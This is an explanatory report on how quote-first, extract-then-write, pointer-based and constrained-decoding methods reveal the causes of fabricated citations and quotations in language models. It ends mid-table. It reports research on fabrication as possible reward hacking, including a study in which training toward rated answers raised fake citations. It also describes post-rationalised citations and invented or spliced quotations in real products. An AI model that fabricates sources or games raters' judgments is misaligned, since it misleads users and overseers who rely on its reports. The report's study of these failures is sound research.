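# Quote-first and extract-then-write generation: what these methods reveal about why AI systems fabricate sources and claims

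## What are quote-first methods, and how can they test causes of fabrication?

In quote-first generation, a large language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text) must copy exact quotations from its sources before it writes the text that relies on them. In extract-then-write, a closely related method, one step selects passages from the sources and a later step writes from them. Developers use both methods to combat fabrication. The term means presenting a source, quotation or sourced claim that the source material does not contain, and it does not imply intent. For example, AI systems cite papers that were never published, quote words that aren't in the source, and attribute claims to real sources that don't contain them.

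The methods are also useful as experiments. We can't tell from a false citation alone what caused it, because the same error can have several causes. Each method blocks some of these causes but not others, so which errors disappear and which remain is evidence about what caused them.

### How a model produces a cited report

On its own, a model can draw only on what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most systems that cite sources add retrieval, in which software searches a collection or the web for passages and puts them into the model's input with the question. These passages are usually paragraphs or blocks of a few hundred words, each with an identifier. The model then writes its answer and adds identifiers after its sentences as citations.

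A deep research agent does this over many steps and ends with a long report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. The agent sends a query to a search engine, gets back titles, addresses and short snippets, then opens some of the pages and reads their full text. When it decides to stop, it writes a report r = f_θ(q, D), where q is the question, D the pool of evidence and θ the model's parameters. The formula shows much of the problem, since r depends on θ as well as D and nothing forces a given sentence to come from D. Yu and colleagues call it "synthesis hallucination" when a report fills gaps in the evidence from the model's memory. With GPT-5 as the judge, they counted it in 25 of 100 runs of one open research framework and in 80 of 100 runs of another. The two frameworks ran on different models,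 so the difference may be due as much to the models as to the frameworks' designs.

Larger agents split the work between components. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined open systems in which a searcher compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) a lead agent that sends out subagents to search in parallel. After the research is finished, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong.

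A model can introduce a false reference whenever it writes an author, title or address itself, and it can alter a quotation whenever it retypes source text. It can also introduce a false claim whenever it rephrases. In a divided agent, this includes every summary and note as well as the final page.

### Three kinds of intervention

A prompt can be enough to make a model extract evidence before writing. Anthropic's *Cite your sources* gives an example in which the model first prints the most relevant quotations in numbered order, or "No relevant quotes" if it finds none, and then answers. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends the same order for long documents and adds an instruction to base the analysis only on the quotations.

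*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller pipeline. The model selects evidence spans, which are exact stretches of source text that will support the output. It then sorts them into ordered clusters, one for each future sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time. It chooses each sentence to maximise p(s_{i+1} | s_{1:i}, C_{i+1}), the sentence's probability given the sentences so far and its own cluster. That cluster then serves as the sentence's citation. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research papers, goes furthest by returning only verbatim spans, or an empty list for a document with nothing relevant.

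A different approach restricts what the model can cite. The system may accept only the identifiers of passages it retrieved, or software may insert the quotation and bibliographic details so that the model never types them. Slobodkin and colleagues look up every selected span in the source by string matching and drop any they cannot find. In the versions they trained for the task, they also constrain decoding so that the model can only produce text that matches the source. Anthropic states that its API's citation feature returns only valid citations. This presumably means that each citation points to a real passage, but that passage can still fail to support the sentence. Giving a model access to a database is a much weaker safeguard than any of these. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a connected model may still invent or corrupt bibliographic data while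 handling the search results.

The remaining option is a verification pass, in which a separate step compares the finished draft's claims or citations with the sources. Anthropic's version asks the model to find a direct quotation for each claim it has drafted and to remove any claim for which it finds none.

Few papers in this field aim to quote sources. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on what they call evidence-based text generation. Of these, 75% aimed to cite, 62% to attribute (to link text to its sources in some broader way) and 13% to quote, with some papers in more than one group. Among the approaches that draw on outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing and 18% write first and look for support later. In 20% the user supplies the evidence, and in 4% the model decides during writing when to search. Most of the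 papers cite whole documents (43%) or paragraphs (40%), and 12% cite single sentences. They searched for papers in February 2025, so these figures predate most current research agents.

### Six candidate causes

An invented example helps distinguish the causes. Suppose a study of patient records contains this sentence: "Use of the drug was associated with lower mortality in patients over 65." The finding is an association, which might exist because doctors gave the drug to healthier patients, and it covers only patients over 65.

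*Recalling references from memory.* A model that has never had this study in its input can still produce a reference for the finding. It combines parts that are each plausible: a title about the drug and mortality in old age, surnames that occur in the field, and a journal that exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) documents references with recombined author lists, titles that nearly paraphrase real papers, and correctly formatted identifiers that don't resolve. Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model, and that the share was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026.

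*Miscopying source text.* Now the study is in the input, and the model misquotes its sentence as "Use of the drug was linked to lower mortality in patients over 60". A language model copies text the same way it writes anything else, by predicting the next word, so it can replace the right word with a more likely one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four medical guidelines, with verbatim quotations. The share of quotations that matched the source ranged from 66.2% to 100% across models, and was above 94% for all but three small models.

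A model may write first and cite afterwards. It writes "The drug helps older people live longer" from general knowledge, then searches for a source and finds the study, which uses similar vocabulary. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation: the model reaches an answer without using the sources, then attaches one that fits. They argue that any system that finishes its answer before searching for citations is unfaithful by design, because the citations cannot reflect how it produced the answer. The answer may still be correct, and if the model had happened to write "associated with lower mortality in patients over 65", a reader could not tell from the text whether it had used the study.

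*Adding to or strengthening a claim in paraphrase.* A model can read and cite a study but still write more than it contains. Suppose a study finds that a drug is associated with lower mortality in patients over 65. Writing "the drug reduces mortality in patients over 65" turns the association into a cause. "Associated with lower mortality in adults" widens the population, and "associated with lower mortality, mainly from heart disease" adds a detail the study doesn't report. Zhang and colleagues sort such failures into unsupported additions, inflated strength, inflated scope and causal upgrades. Additions made up the vast majority. Causal upgrades, the textbook example, were rare (at most five for any model), perhaps because clinical guidelines consist largely of recommendations and report few associations.

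Evidence can be lost as agents pass it along. Suppose a searcher shortens a sentence from a study to "lower mortality in patients over 65". The researcher notes "drug: lower mortality", and the orchestrator, which never opened the study, writes "The drug lowers mortality". That claim is fairly faithful to the note, but the age limit is gone. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can degrade at each handover. They therefore judge each agent against its own input, because comparing the final report with the original study would show that something went wrong but not where.

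*Training that rewards apparent support.* After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it towards answers that people or other programs rate highly. A rater who never opens the sources cannot tell whether they support the answer. A model trained this way might write a sentence about the drug's effect on the kidneys, for which it found no source, and cite the mortality study anyway.

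Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this last idea in a preregistered study of 900 questions. Some had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. If models fabricate simply because they cannot produce the right reference, they should behave much the same on questions with obscure sources as on those with none, but if reward drives fabrication, their behaviour should differ. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before this later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised it sharply, but only in models that had gone through the training. However, the rise was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, and the rest of the results could be explained by models simply doing as they were asked when a prompt requested citations. Naboulsi concludes that the answer is "possibly, but not proven", and that proof would need an experiment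 that changes the reward during training.

The six causes overlap, and one can lead to another. Training, for example, could be why a model recalls references from memory or adds citations after writing. A single sentence, such as "The drug reduces mortality in patients over 65", could come from post-rationalisation, careless paraphrase or a note that lost its qualifier. Blocking one of these causes might show which was responsible, whereas reading the sentence more closely would not.

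### What each method should remove

| Intervention | Cause it blocks | Errors that should vanish | Errors that should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model quotes before it writes | Writing first and citing afterwards, provided the text really depends on the quotations | Claims with no source text behind them | Miscopied quotations; additions and inflation in paraphrase |
| A separate step writes from exact spans | Writing first and citing afterwards; loss between steps, where spans replace notes | Citations to text that played no part in the writing; qualifiers lost in summaries | Additions and inflation; spans that lost their context when the system cut them out |
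| The system accepts citations only to retrieved passages | Recalling references from memory | References to works that do not exist | Real passages behind claims they do not support |
| Software copies the quotation | Miscopying | Altered quotations | Exact quotations beside overstated claims |
| Verification pass | None at its origin; it removes some of the results of all six | Whatever the checker recognises, such as dead references and plain lack of support | Errors the checker misses; correct citations to sources the model never used |

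In the drug example, restricting citations to retrieved passages removes the non-existent paper, and having software copy the quotations removes "over 60". Neither safeguard corrects "reduces". A system with both could still print the study's exact sentence beside a claim that overstates it, and Zhang and colleagues found that exact quotations often do not fully support the claims they accompany. A reader could at least notice the overstatement by comparing the claim with the quotation.

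Training has no row because nothing a system does while writing changes how its developers trained the model. The training account predicts that a model pushed to look well sourced, but unable to invent references, will instead cite real ones that do not fit.

Testing these methods requires separate measures for different kinds of error. Verbatim compliance is the share of quotations that match the source under a stated rule, and it can vary greatly with the rule. For claude-haiku-4.5, Zhang and colleagues found that 44.8% of quotations matched character for character, but 69.0% matched once they allowed for differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. Full support means that the cited text establishes every point of the claim, and partial support means that it establishes only some. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support. Citation precision is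 the share of citations that are relevant and needed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give 0.72. Citation coverage is the share of claims that have any citation, whether or not it supports them. Topic coverage is how much of what the question asks for the answer contains. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics in the 134 papers they examined and only two evaluation frameworks that more than one paper used, so readers can seldom compare figures from different experiments directly.

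### Limits of the inference

A design that makes one error impossible may only change the form the error takes. Suppose a system produces 100 citations, of which 10 name no real source, 20 name real sources that do not support the claim, and 70 are sound. If the developers then restrict citations to retrieved passages, the number of invented sources must fall to zero, so we learn almost nothing about the model from that drop. We learn more from how the number of citations to real but unsupportive sources changes.

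| | Invented | Real but unsupportive | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| After, if the errors are repaired | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| After, if the errors are displaced | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| After, if the claims are dropped | 0 | 20 | 70 | 90 |

If 20 out of 100 citations are unsupportive, the model apparently invented references because it lacked real ones, and used real ones properly once it had them. That points to recall from memory as the cause of the fabrication. If 30 are unsupportive, the restriction has only changed the type of error, and whatever made the model cite without support still affects it. Possible causes include training, or an instruction to cite something after every sentence combined with a search that failed to find the right passage. This displacement of one error by another is therefore evidence against memory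 as the whole explanation, but it doesn't identify what else is responsible.

Even the reassuring count of 20 is weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the invented references might have become misused real ones while five of the old misuses were corrected, leaving the total unchanged. Only comparing the results claim by claim can rule that out.

In the last row, the system has stopped making ten claims. None of its citations got better or worse, but the share of unsupportive citations rises from 20% to 22%, while the share of bad citations of either kind falls from 30% to 22%. Methods that require evidence encourage this kind of improvement, because the easiest way to avoid an unsupported claim is to make fewer claims. If a report with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, shrinks to 20 claims with 18 supported, its rate rises from 75% to 90%, but the reader loses 12 supported claims. A change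 of format can also affect how many claims are counted. Zhang and colleagues noticed that claude-haiku-4.5 often put quoted evidence into the running text. Many of its sentences were never counted because little of the claim was left once the citations were stripped out.

Placing a quotation before the text does not prove that the text depends on it. The model can also draw on the rest of the document and on its parameters as it writes. If it is already inclined to write that the drug reduces mortality, it may select the study's sentence to suit that answer, which makes the quotation a post-rationalisation even though it comes first. Extract-then-write reduces these other influences but does not always eliminate them. In the prompted version of their pipeline, Slobodkin and colleagues mark the chosen spans inside the source documents, so the model can still draw on unmarked text when it writes.

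Wallat and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a citation is faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Readers can check support from the finished page alone, and a search log shows what the system retrieved. Testing causal influence requires an experiment, such as altering the quoted sentence and seeing whether the claim changes.

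## How often do models invent or alter quotations?

The most extreme kind of false quotation is one with no source. When Microsoft Copilot analysed interviews about healthcare after Brexit, it quoted a sentence calling workforce immigration "an existential issue, especially for Scotland". In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) report that they couldn't find the sentence in the interviews, or even the remarks it might have come from.

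A model can put quotation marks around its own paraphrase of a source, or make a smaller change to the source's wording without marking it. For example, one document Copilot analysed described a 2014 New Zealand study which showed that traffic light food labels were the best way to communicate nutritional content. Copilot's quotation kept most of the wording but began "The traffic light labelling system was the best way", so it presented one study's finding as fact.

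A splice combines real words from a source in a sequence that the source does not contain. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage and instead joined sentences from different parts of it. Lastly, a model can copy a quotation perfectly but attribute it to the wrong speaker or document. Searching the whole collection for the quotation will not catch this error, because the words do appear in the collection.

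### A summary printed as speech

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article attributed the quotation to a speech in March and ran in print and online, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The newspaper corrected it on 1 May.

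According to the newspaper's note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the remark was an "A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the AI had "rendered as a quotation", and the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The note adds that Poilievre did not use the word in the April speech that the corrected article quotes instead. The AI had therefore put a paraphrase in quotation marks, and searching a transcript for the quoted words would have exposed the error.

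Two months earlier, the technology site Ars Technica had retracted an article about a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* quotes the editor's apology for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". According to *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter said he had been trying to use an experimental tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material". His explanation doesn't establish which step produced the false quotations, but it shows that intending to extract exact text doesn't protect against them if nobody compares the result with the source.

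### Why a model can miscopy text in its input

A language model writes a quotation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Having the source sentence in the input makes that sentence's next word much more likely, but training also favours the word that usually comes next in similar sentences. If the source contains an odd phrase, a speaker's stumble or an unexpected number, the model may replace it with something more common. The model then continues from its own mistake, which makes further changes more likely.

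Small error rates add up over a long quotation. If a model copies each token correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it copies a quotation of n tokens without error with probability pⁿ. For 40 tokens, this probability is 96% when p is 0.999 but only 67% when p is 0.99. This is only a rough guide, because real errors probably cluster where the text is hard to copy.

### How software checks a quotation

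Software that checks quotations typically starts by searching the cited source for an exact match. If it finds none, it normalises both texts, for instance by ignoring capitals, treating different dashes as the same and collapsing extra spaces, and searches again. If there is still no match and the quotation contains an ellipsis, the software splits the quotation there and looks for the pieces in order. A quotation fails the check if none of these searches finds it.

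Suppose the source reads: "The drug did not lower mortality in patients aged 65–80, even at high doses."

| Quotation | First rule that accepts it | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not lower mortality in patients aged 65–80" | Exact match | None |
| "the drug did not lower mortality in patients aged 65-80" | Normalised match | None |
| "The drug did not lower mortality … even at high doses" | Match with ellipsis | Loses the age range |
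| "The drug did … lower mortality in patients aged 65–80" | Match with ellipsis | Reverses the finding |
| "The drug did not reduce mortality in patients aged 65–80" | None | None |
| "The drug did not lower mortality in patients aged 60–80" | None | Wrong age range |

The check accepts the quotation that reverses the finding and rejects the one that only swaps "lower" for "reduce", because it compares only characters, not their meaning. Normalisation can also cause errors. If it strips out all punctuation, for example, "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" become the same string.

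Some systems use looser, "fuzzy" rules because exact ones reject so many harmless differences. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) accepts a match if the number of tokens that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced is at most 15% of the quotation's length, and no more than ten. If we count words as tokens, "The drug did lower mortality in patients aged 65–80" has nine tokens and needs one insertion, a difference of 11%. It passes, even with no ellipsis to mark the missing word, and so does the version with the wrong age range.

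*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, has an even looser rule. It searches the source document for parts of the quotation, called anchors, and calculates a score of 0.7c + 0.3h, where h is the share of anchors with at least 60% of their tokens matched and c is the average match among those anchors. A quotation counts as verified if it scores above 0.6. If every anchor matches at exactly 60%, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72, so a quotation can pass with four in ten tokens wrong. The system halves the score when the matched parts are more than 300 tokens apart, so quotations spliced from distant passages score at most 0.5 and fail, but those spliced from closer passages can still pass.

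### Quoting text that the model has been given

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful breakdown of unmatched quotations. The researchers gave six models 67 veterinary questions, each with up to ten research articles, and told them to support every claim with an excerpt, a source identifier and line numbers. The excerpts averaged 128 characters. Software searched for each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted those it couldn't match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and excerpts that were at least partly invented. Gemini agreed with human labels 89% of the time on a sample of 100.

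| Model | Exact, at the cited lines | Verbatim, allowing ellipses and formatting | Faithful paraphrase | Invented, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

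(The last two columns follow by subtraction from the cumulative percentages that Kartáč and colleagues report.)

GPT-5.4 looks much worse than Gemini under the strictest rule, largely because it used ellipses so often. Some excerpts were word for word correct but attributed to the wrong lines, a mild form of misattribution since the quotation still comes from the cited article. Ignoring the line numbers raised DeepSeek's exact matches from 71.4% to 77.0% and Mistral's from 41.5% to 49.7%.

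Other tests with supplied text give similar results. Chapman and Lassmann (2026), in *Interaction-finder*, used GPT-5-mini to extract about 200,000 quotations from biology papers, and software matched 98% of them to the source text with a similarity of at least 0.8. The model got a second attempt at near misses, which may have inflated that figure. On a single topic, the failure rate was 13% for GPT-5-nano, 2% for GPT-5-mini and 1% for GPT-5. *FIRME* (2026), which checks both the quoted evidence and the names that models take from it, reports hallucination rates of 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6% for GPT-5.4-mini on investor calls. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, results ranged from 66% to 100%, with most of the fourteen models near the top.

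### Interviews and news

Results for finished products are much worse. Jowsey and colleagues uploaded five published sets of interviews and other documents to Copilot in September 2024 and asked for four to eight themes, with quotations, in at most 800 words. Averaged over the five sets, 36.0% of the quotations were correct, 6.5% were modified and 57.5% were fabricated. All 14 quotations from one set were accurate, so by the averages about 33 of the 44 quotations from the other four sets were fabricated. In *Correction*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) later replaced three supplementary files, including the list of reported quotations.

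Jowsey and colleagues also could not trace 14.8% of the quotations that human researchers had published in the original studies. Many of these may well be genuine, because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews.

Copilot took most of its quotations from the first two or three pages of files that sometimes ran to more than 150 pages. The software may have passed only part of each file to the model. If so, the model did not receive all the text the user had supplied, and it generated plausible text in place of what was missing.

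De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the design of the test. He reanalysed one of the five datasets with GPT-4o, one interview at a time, and obtained 273 quotations. He checked 21 and traced all of them to the interviews, but four had words missing. In the example he prints, a practitioner says there is never any "childcare or school holidays or whatever", and several words later mentions something "we need to be able to provide". The model's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", with the cut unmarked. De Paoli considers this acceptable tightening and notes that the original researchers also trimmed the sentence. Under the strict rule it counts as a splice, and the score is 17 out of 21, or 81%.

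His result suggests that Copilot's wholly invented quotations were avoidable. It can't show which change helped, because he used a different model and prompt and divided the data differently. *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* also found the milder problem, with Copilot rephrasing participants' words in an analysis whose method required them verbatim.

News assistants fall in between. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It gave them access to its website and had its journalists review the answers, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited. Separate figures for the two errors would be more useful, because an altered quotation suggests that the assistant had some version of the text, while a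 missing one may have come from another page or been invented. The European Broadcasting Union ran a second round of the research and published it with a toolkit for improving assistants' answers (EBU, 2025).

### Quoting from memory

Without the source text, a model has to reconstruct the wording from its parameters. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby* Llama 2 70B could reproduce. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it reproduced 7.24% of the tested sequences exactly. For 20.91%, it had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. Newer models may have memorised more than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. But *The Great Gatsby* is an unusually favourable case, because few research papers or interviews are reprinted so often.

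Invented quotations also appear in court filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. That total covers several types of error, and false quotations from real cases are only one of them. In one filing, the plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' power to "police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real 1991 decision that doesn't contain it.

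Liu and colleagues also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft 92 legal documents, which produced over 8,000 case citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates don't cover quotations, so they are a lower bound on the errors, since a model can cite a real case correctly and still make up what the judge wrote.

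### Copying errors or recall?

Putting the source in the input seems to prevent most invented quotations, as we would expect if models invent them because the source is missing. Five of the six models in the veterinary test invented fewer than 2% of their excerpts, and no current model is likely to recite research articles that accurately from memory. This comparison is between different experiments, but the gap is large. Recall from memory, or an attempt at it, is therefore the better explanation for quotations with no source. When such quotations appear in a product that supposedly had the document, it is worth checking whether the text reached the model.

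The remaining errors are mostly faithful paraphrases, which outnumbered invented quotations for every model Kartáč and colleagues tested, including the weakest. In these cases the model conveyed the content of the right passage but did not reproduce its wording. Remembering more of the literature would not obviously prevent these errors, but copying more accurately would, which fits the drop in failures from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 on the same task.

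A single altered word is harder to classify. A model that writes "reduce" for "lower" has made a copying error, but its preference for "reduce" came from training, and it may have memorised a competing version of a famous text. One could separate copying errors from the effects of memory by giving a model a well-known passage with a few words changed and asking for an exact quotation. If the model restored the original words, memory would have overridden the input. Errors elsewhere in the passage would suggest a copying problem.

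## What changes when software supplies the quotation and the source identifier?

Without search, even recent models often invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested this with 69 passages from published papers. The researchers removed one reference from each passage, asked the models to supply it, and searched four bibliographic indexes for every title. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the indexes. The share ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B. The task was probably harder than ordinary citing, because 50 of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and there may be no real paper that fits some of them.

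Refusals make these fabrication rates hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that seldom declined, fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore has the lowest rate of all 26 models when refusals are included, but a higher rate than Sonnet 4.5 when they are excluded. A refusal doesn't mislead anyone, but only two of the models declined more than 3% of the prompts.

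Even references to real papers often contained errors. Among those with a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal but only 51.7% had the right authors. The model typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. This looks like recall from memory, since other papers usually mention a work by its first author alone, while a database would supply the whole list.

### Checking identifiers and blocking tokens

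The simplest safeguard is to number the passages. Suppose a system retrieves eight passages, numbers them 1 to 8 and tells the model to cite by number. Software then looks up each cited number and prints the stored title and address. If the model cites passage 11, the lookup fails, and the software can delete the citation or ask the model to try again. An invented source can't get through, as long as the model never types titles or web addresses itself. But if the model cites passage 3 when the evidence is in passage 5, the software still accepts the citation.

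Constrained decoding prevents the error while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary. Software works out the set A of tokens that would keep the output within the permitted text, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ_{u∈A} p(u), for t in A.

For a citation number, A contains only the numbers 1 to 8. For a quotation, A contains only tokens that continue some stretch of the source.

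Suppose a source contains the sentences "The drug lowered blood pressure in all age groups" and "The drug did not lower mortality". The model has just claimed that the drug lowers mortality and must now quote a whole sentence as evidence.

| Quotation so far | Model's own probabilities | Tokens the source permits | Probabilities after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug" | "reduced" 50%, "lowered" 40%, "did" 5%, others 5% | "lowered", "did" | "lowered" 89%, "did" 11% |
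| "The drug lowered" | "mortality" 85%, "blood" 5%, others 10% | "blood" | "blood" 100% |

From there the source permits only one continuation, so the model supports a claim about mortality with an exact but irrelevant quotation about blood pressure. Without the constraint, it would probably have written "The drug reduced mortality", a false quotation that a string check would have rejected. The irrelevant quotation passes that check. This error can occur because the software blocks tokens one step at a time, and nothing at the first step shows that "lowered" leads only to blood pressure.

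### GopherCite, an early system with constrained quotations

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built a system called GopherCite at DeepMind. It wrote a claim, then a document title, then a quotation, and during the quotation software could block any token that didn't match the source. In terms of probability, for a question q and documents c:

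P(answer, evidence | q, c) = P(answer | q, c) × P(evidence | answer, q, c).

The model writes its answer before the quotation, so the quotation cannot influence the answer. The documents in the model's input can still influence it, but the model picks the quotation to suit a claim it has already made. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects the model's reason for the claim.

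After a short round of training on good examples, their largest model copied perfectly about 75% of the time without the constraint. But exact copying did not ensure support. They tested the untrained model on 121 questions that asked for an explanation, giving it a few examples to follow and constraining its quotations. Human raters judged only 20.7% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. The figure was 42.1% when a simple program instead chose the source sentences that shared the most wording with the answer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the program could use longer extracts and had eight answers to choose from.

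Better selection helped much more. Menick and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers raters would prefer, then used it to train the system further and to choose the best of 16 answers. This brought the share to 66.9%, and the best version for short factual questions reached 80.0%. Letting the system decline the 30% of questions on which it scored worst raised these figures to over 80% and over 90%, respectively.

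### Pointing to text instead of copying it

A model can avoid copying by giving a pointer to a position in the source, such as a line number. Software then prints the text stored there. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with asking the model to copy relevant sentences from hospital guidelines. On 96 questions about acute care, the open model GPT-OSS-120B recovered 94.1% of the words in the reference answers by pointing and 82.8% by copying.

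However, the share of the model's output that matched the reference answers fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, and the average answer grew from 45 words to 109. This may be because the model has to write very little to point to another line. The scoring may also have favoured pointers, since clinicians had built these reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines. On cancer guidelines, where clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, recall was 56.9% with pointers and 52.7% with copying, a difference that was not statistically significant.

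These scores measure how well the model chose its text. They can't tell us how many copying errors the pointers prevented.

Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a similar method for medical software. Each passage has a unique reference string. The model writes commentary that includes quotations and gives the string for each one. Software then discards the model's version of every quotation, looks up the string, and displays the stored passage on a blue background. If the string doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.

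One of Yeung's examples uses G43.1, the code for migraine with aura in an international classification of diseases. If the model wrote G43.0 by mistake, the reader would see the exact text for migraine without aura. The software would also have discarded the model's own version of the quotation, which might have revealed the error. Comparing the two versions before discarding one would be an easy additional check.

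In a preliminary test of 60 questions on unpublished data, Yeung found that invented details in the commentary fell from 12% to 2% and the share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%. The lookup can't have caused the drop in invented details, because it happens after the model has written the commentary and changes only the quotations. If the drop is real, it must come from Yeung's other changes, such as smaller passages and an instruction to cite everything. Willison (2024) pointed out that the model could still choose misleading quotations or invent details in the text around them.

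### Anthropic's Citations feature

Anthropic launched a pointer system for developers in January 2025. Software first divides the documents into sentences. Claude then writes its answer and marks the sentences it is citing in a standard format, which software converts into positions and copied text. Anthropic's *Citations* gives the example of a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the user asks for the two colours, the answer "green" is linked to characters 0 to 20, and "blue" to characters 20 to 36. Counting starts at zero and leaves out the end position, so 0 to 20 covers the first sentence and the space after it. The feature returns page numbers for PDFs and block numbers for documents that developers have divided themselves.

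An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out citations to documents the developer never supplied, but a citation can still fail to support the claim. Some output may also have no citation. The current version tells developers who extract data to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, since the API guarantees neither.

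In an example from Anthropic's tutorial *Citations* (2024), a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a tracking number. The chatbot cites two sentences from the help pages, then adds without a citation that the order "likely hasn't shipped yet". This is a sensible inference, but the citations feature would also return an invented statement without a citation.

Claude cites plain text documents in whole sentences, so it can't cut a "not" out of the middle of one, but a quotation can still lose context from earlier sentences. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, tried the feature on his own review of developments in AI. One of the passages it returned begins with his relief that "this has changed completely", but leaves out the earlier text that explains what "this" was. Quotations from PDFs may also differ from the printed page, because the software copies text it extracted from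 the file. In the tutorial's PDF example, a stray control character has replaced the hyphen in "self-improvement".

Anthropic (2025) reports that in its internal evaluations the feature increased recall by up to 15% and outperformed most systems that developers built themselves. It also quotes the head of Endex, a financial software company and customer, who said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%. The 10% combines two kinds of error, so we can't tell how many sources the old system invented. The design itself would explain a fall to zero in invented sources. The extra references are an improvement only if they support the claims.

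### Copying bibliographic records from a database

The same approach works for reference lists. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes a tool that connects a model to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches for a paper and passes its database key to the tool. The tool fetches the record and writes it straight to a file, so the model never retypes the authors or title. If the key doesn't exist, the model gets an error and can try again.

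To test the tool, its developer gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents 104 vague descriptions of real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times. One group had only web search, another could search DBLP but typed out the records itself, and a third used the direct export.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP, model types the record | DBLP, software copies the record |
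|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, complete record | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, missing details | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Corrupted details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
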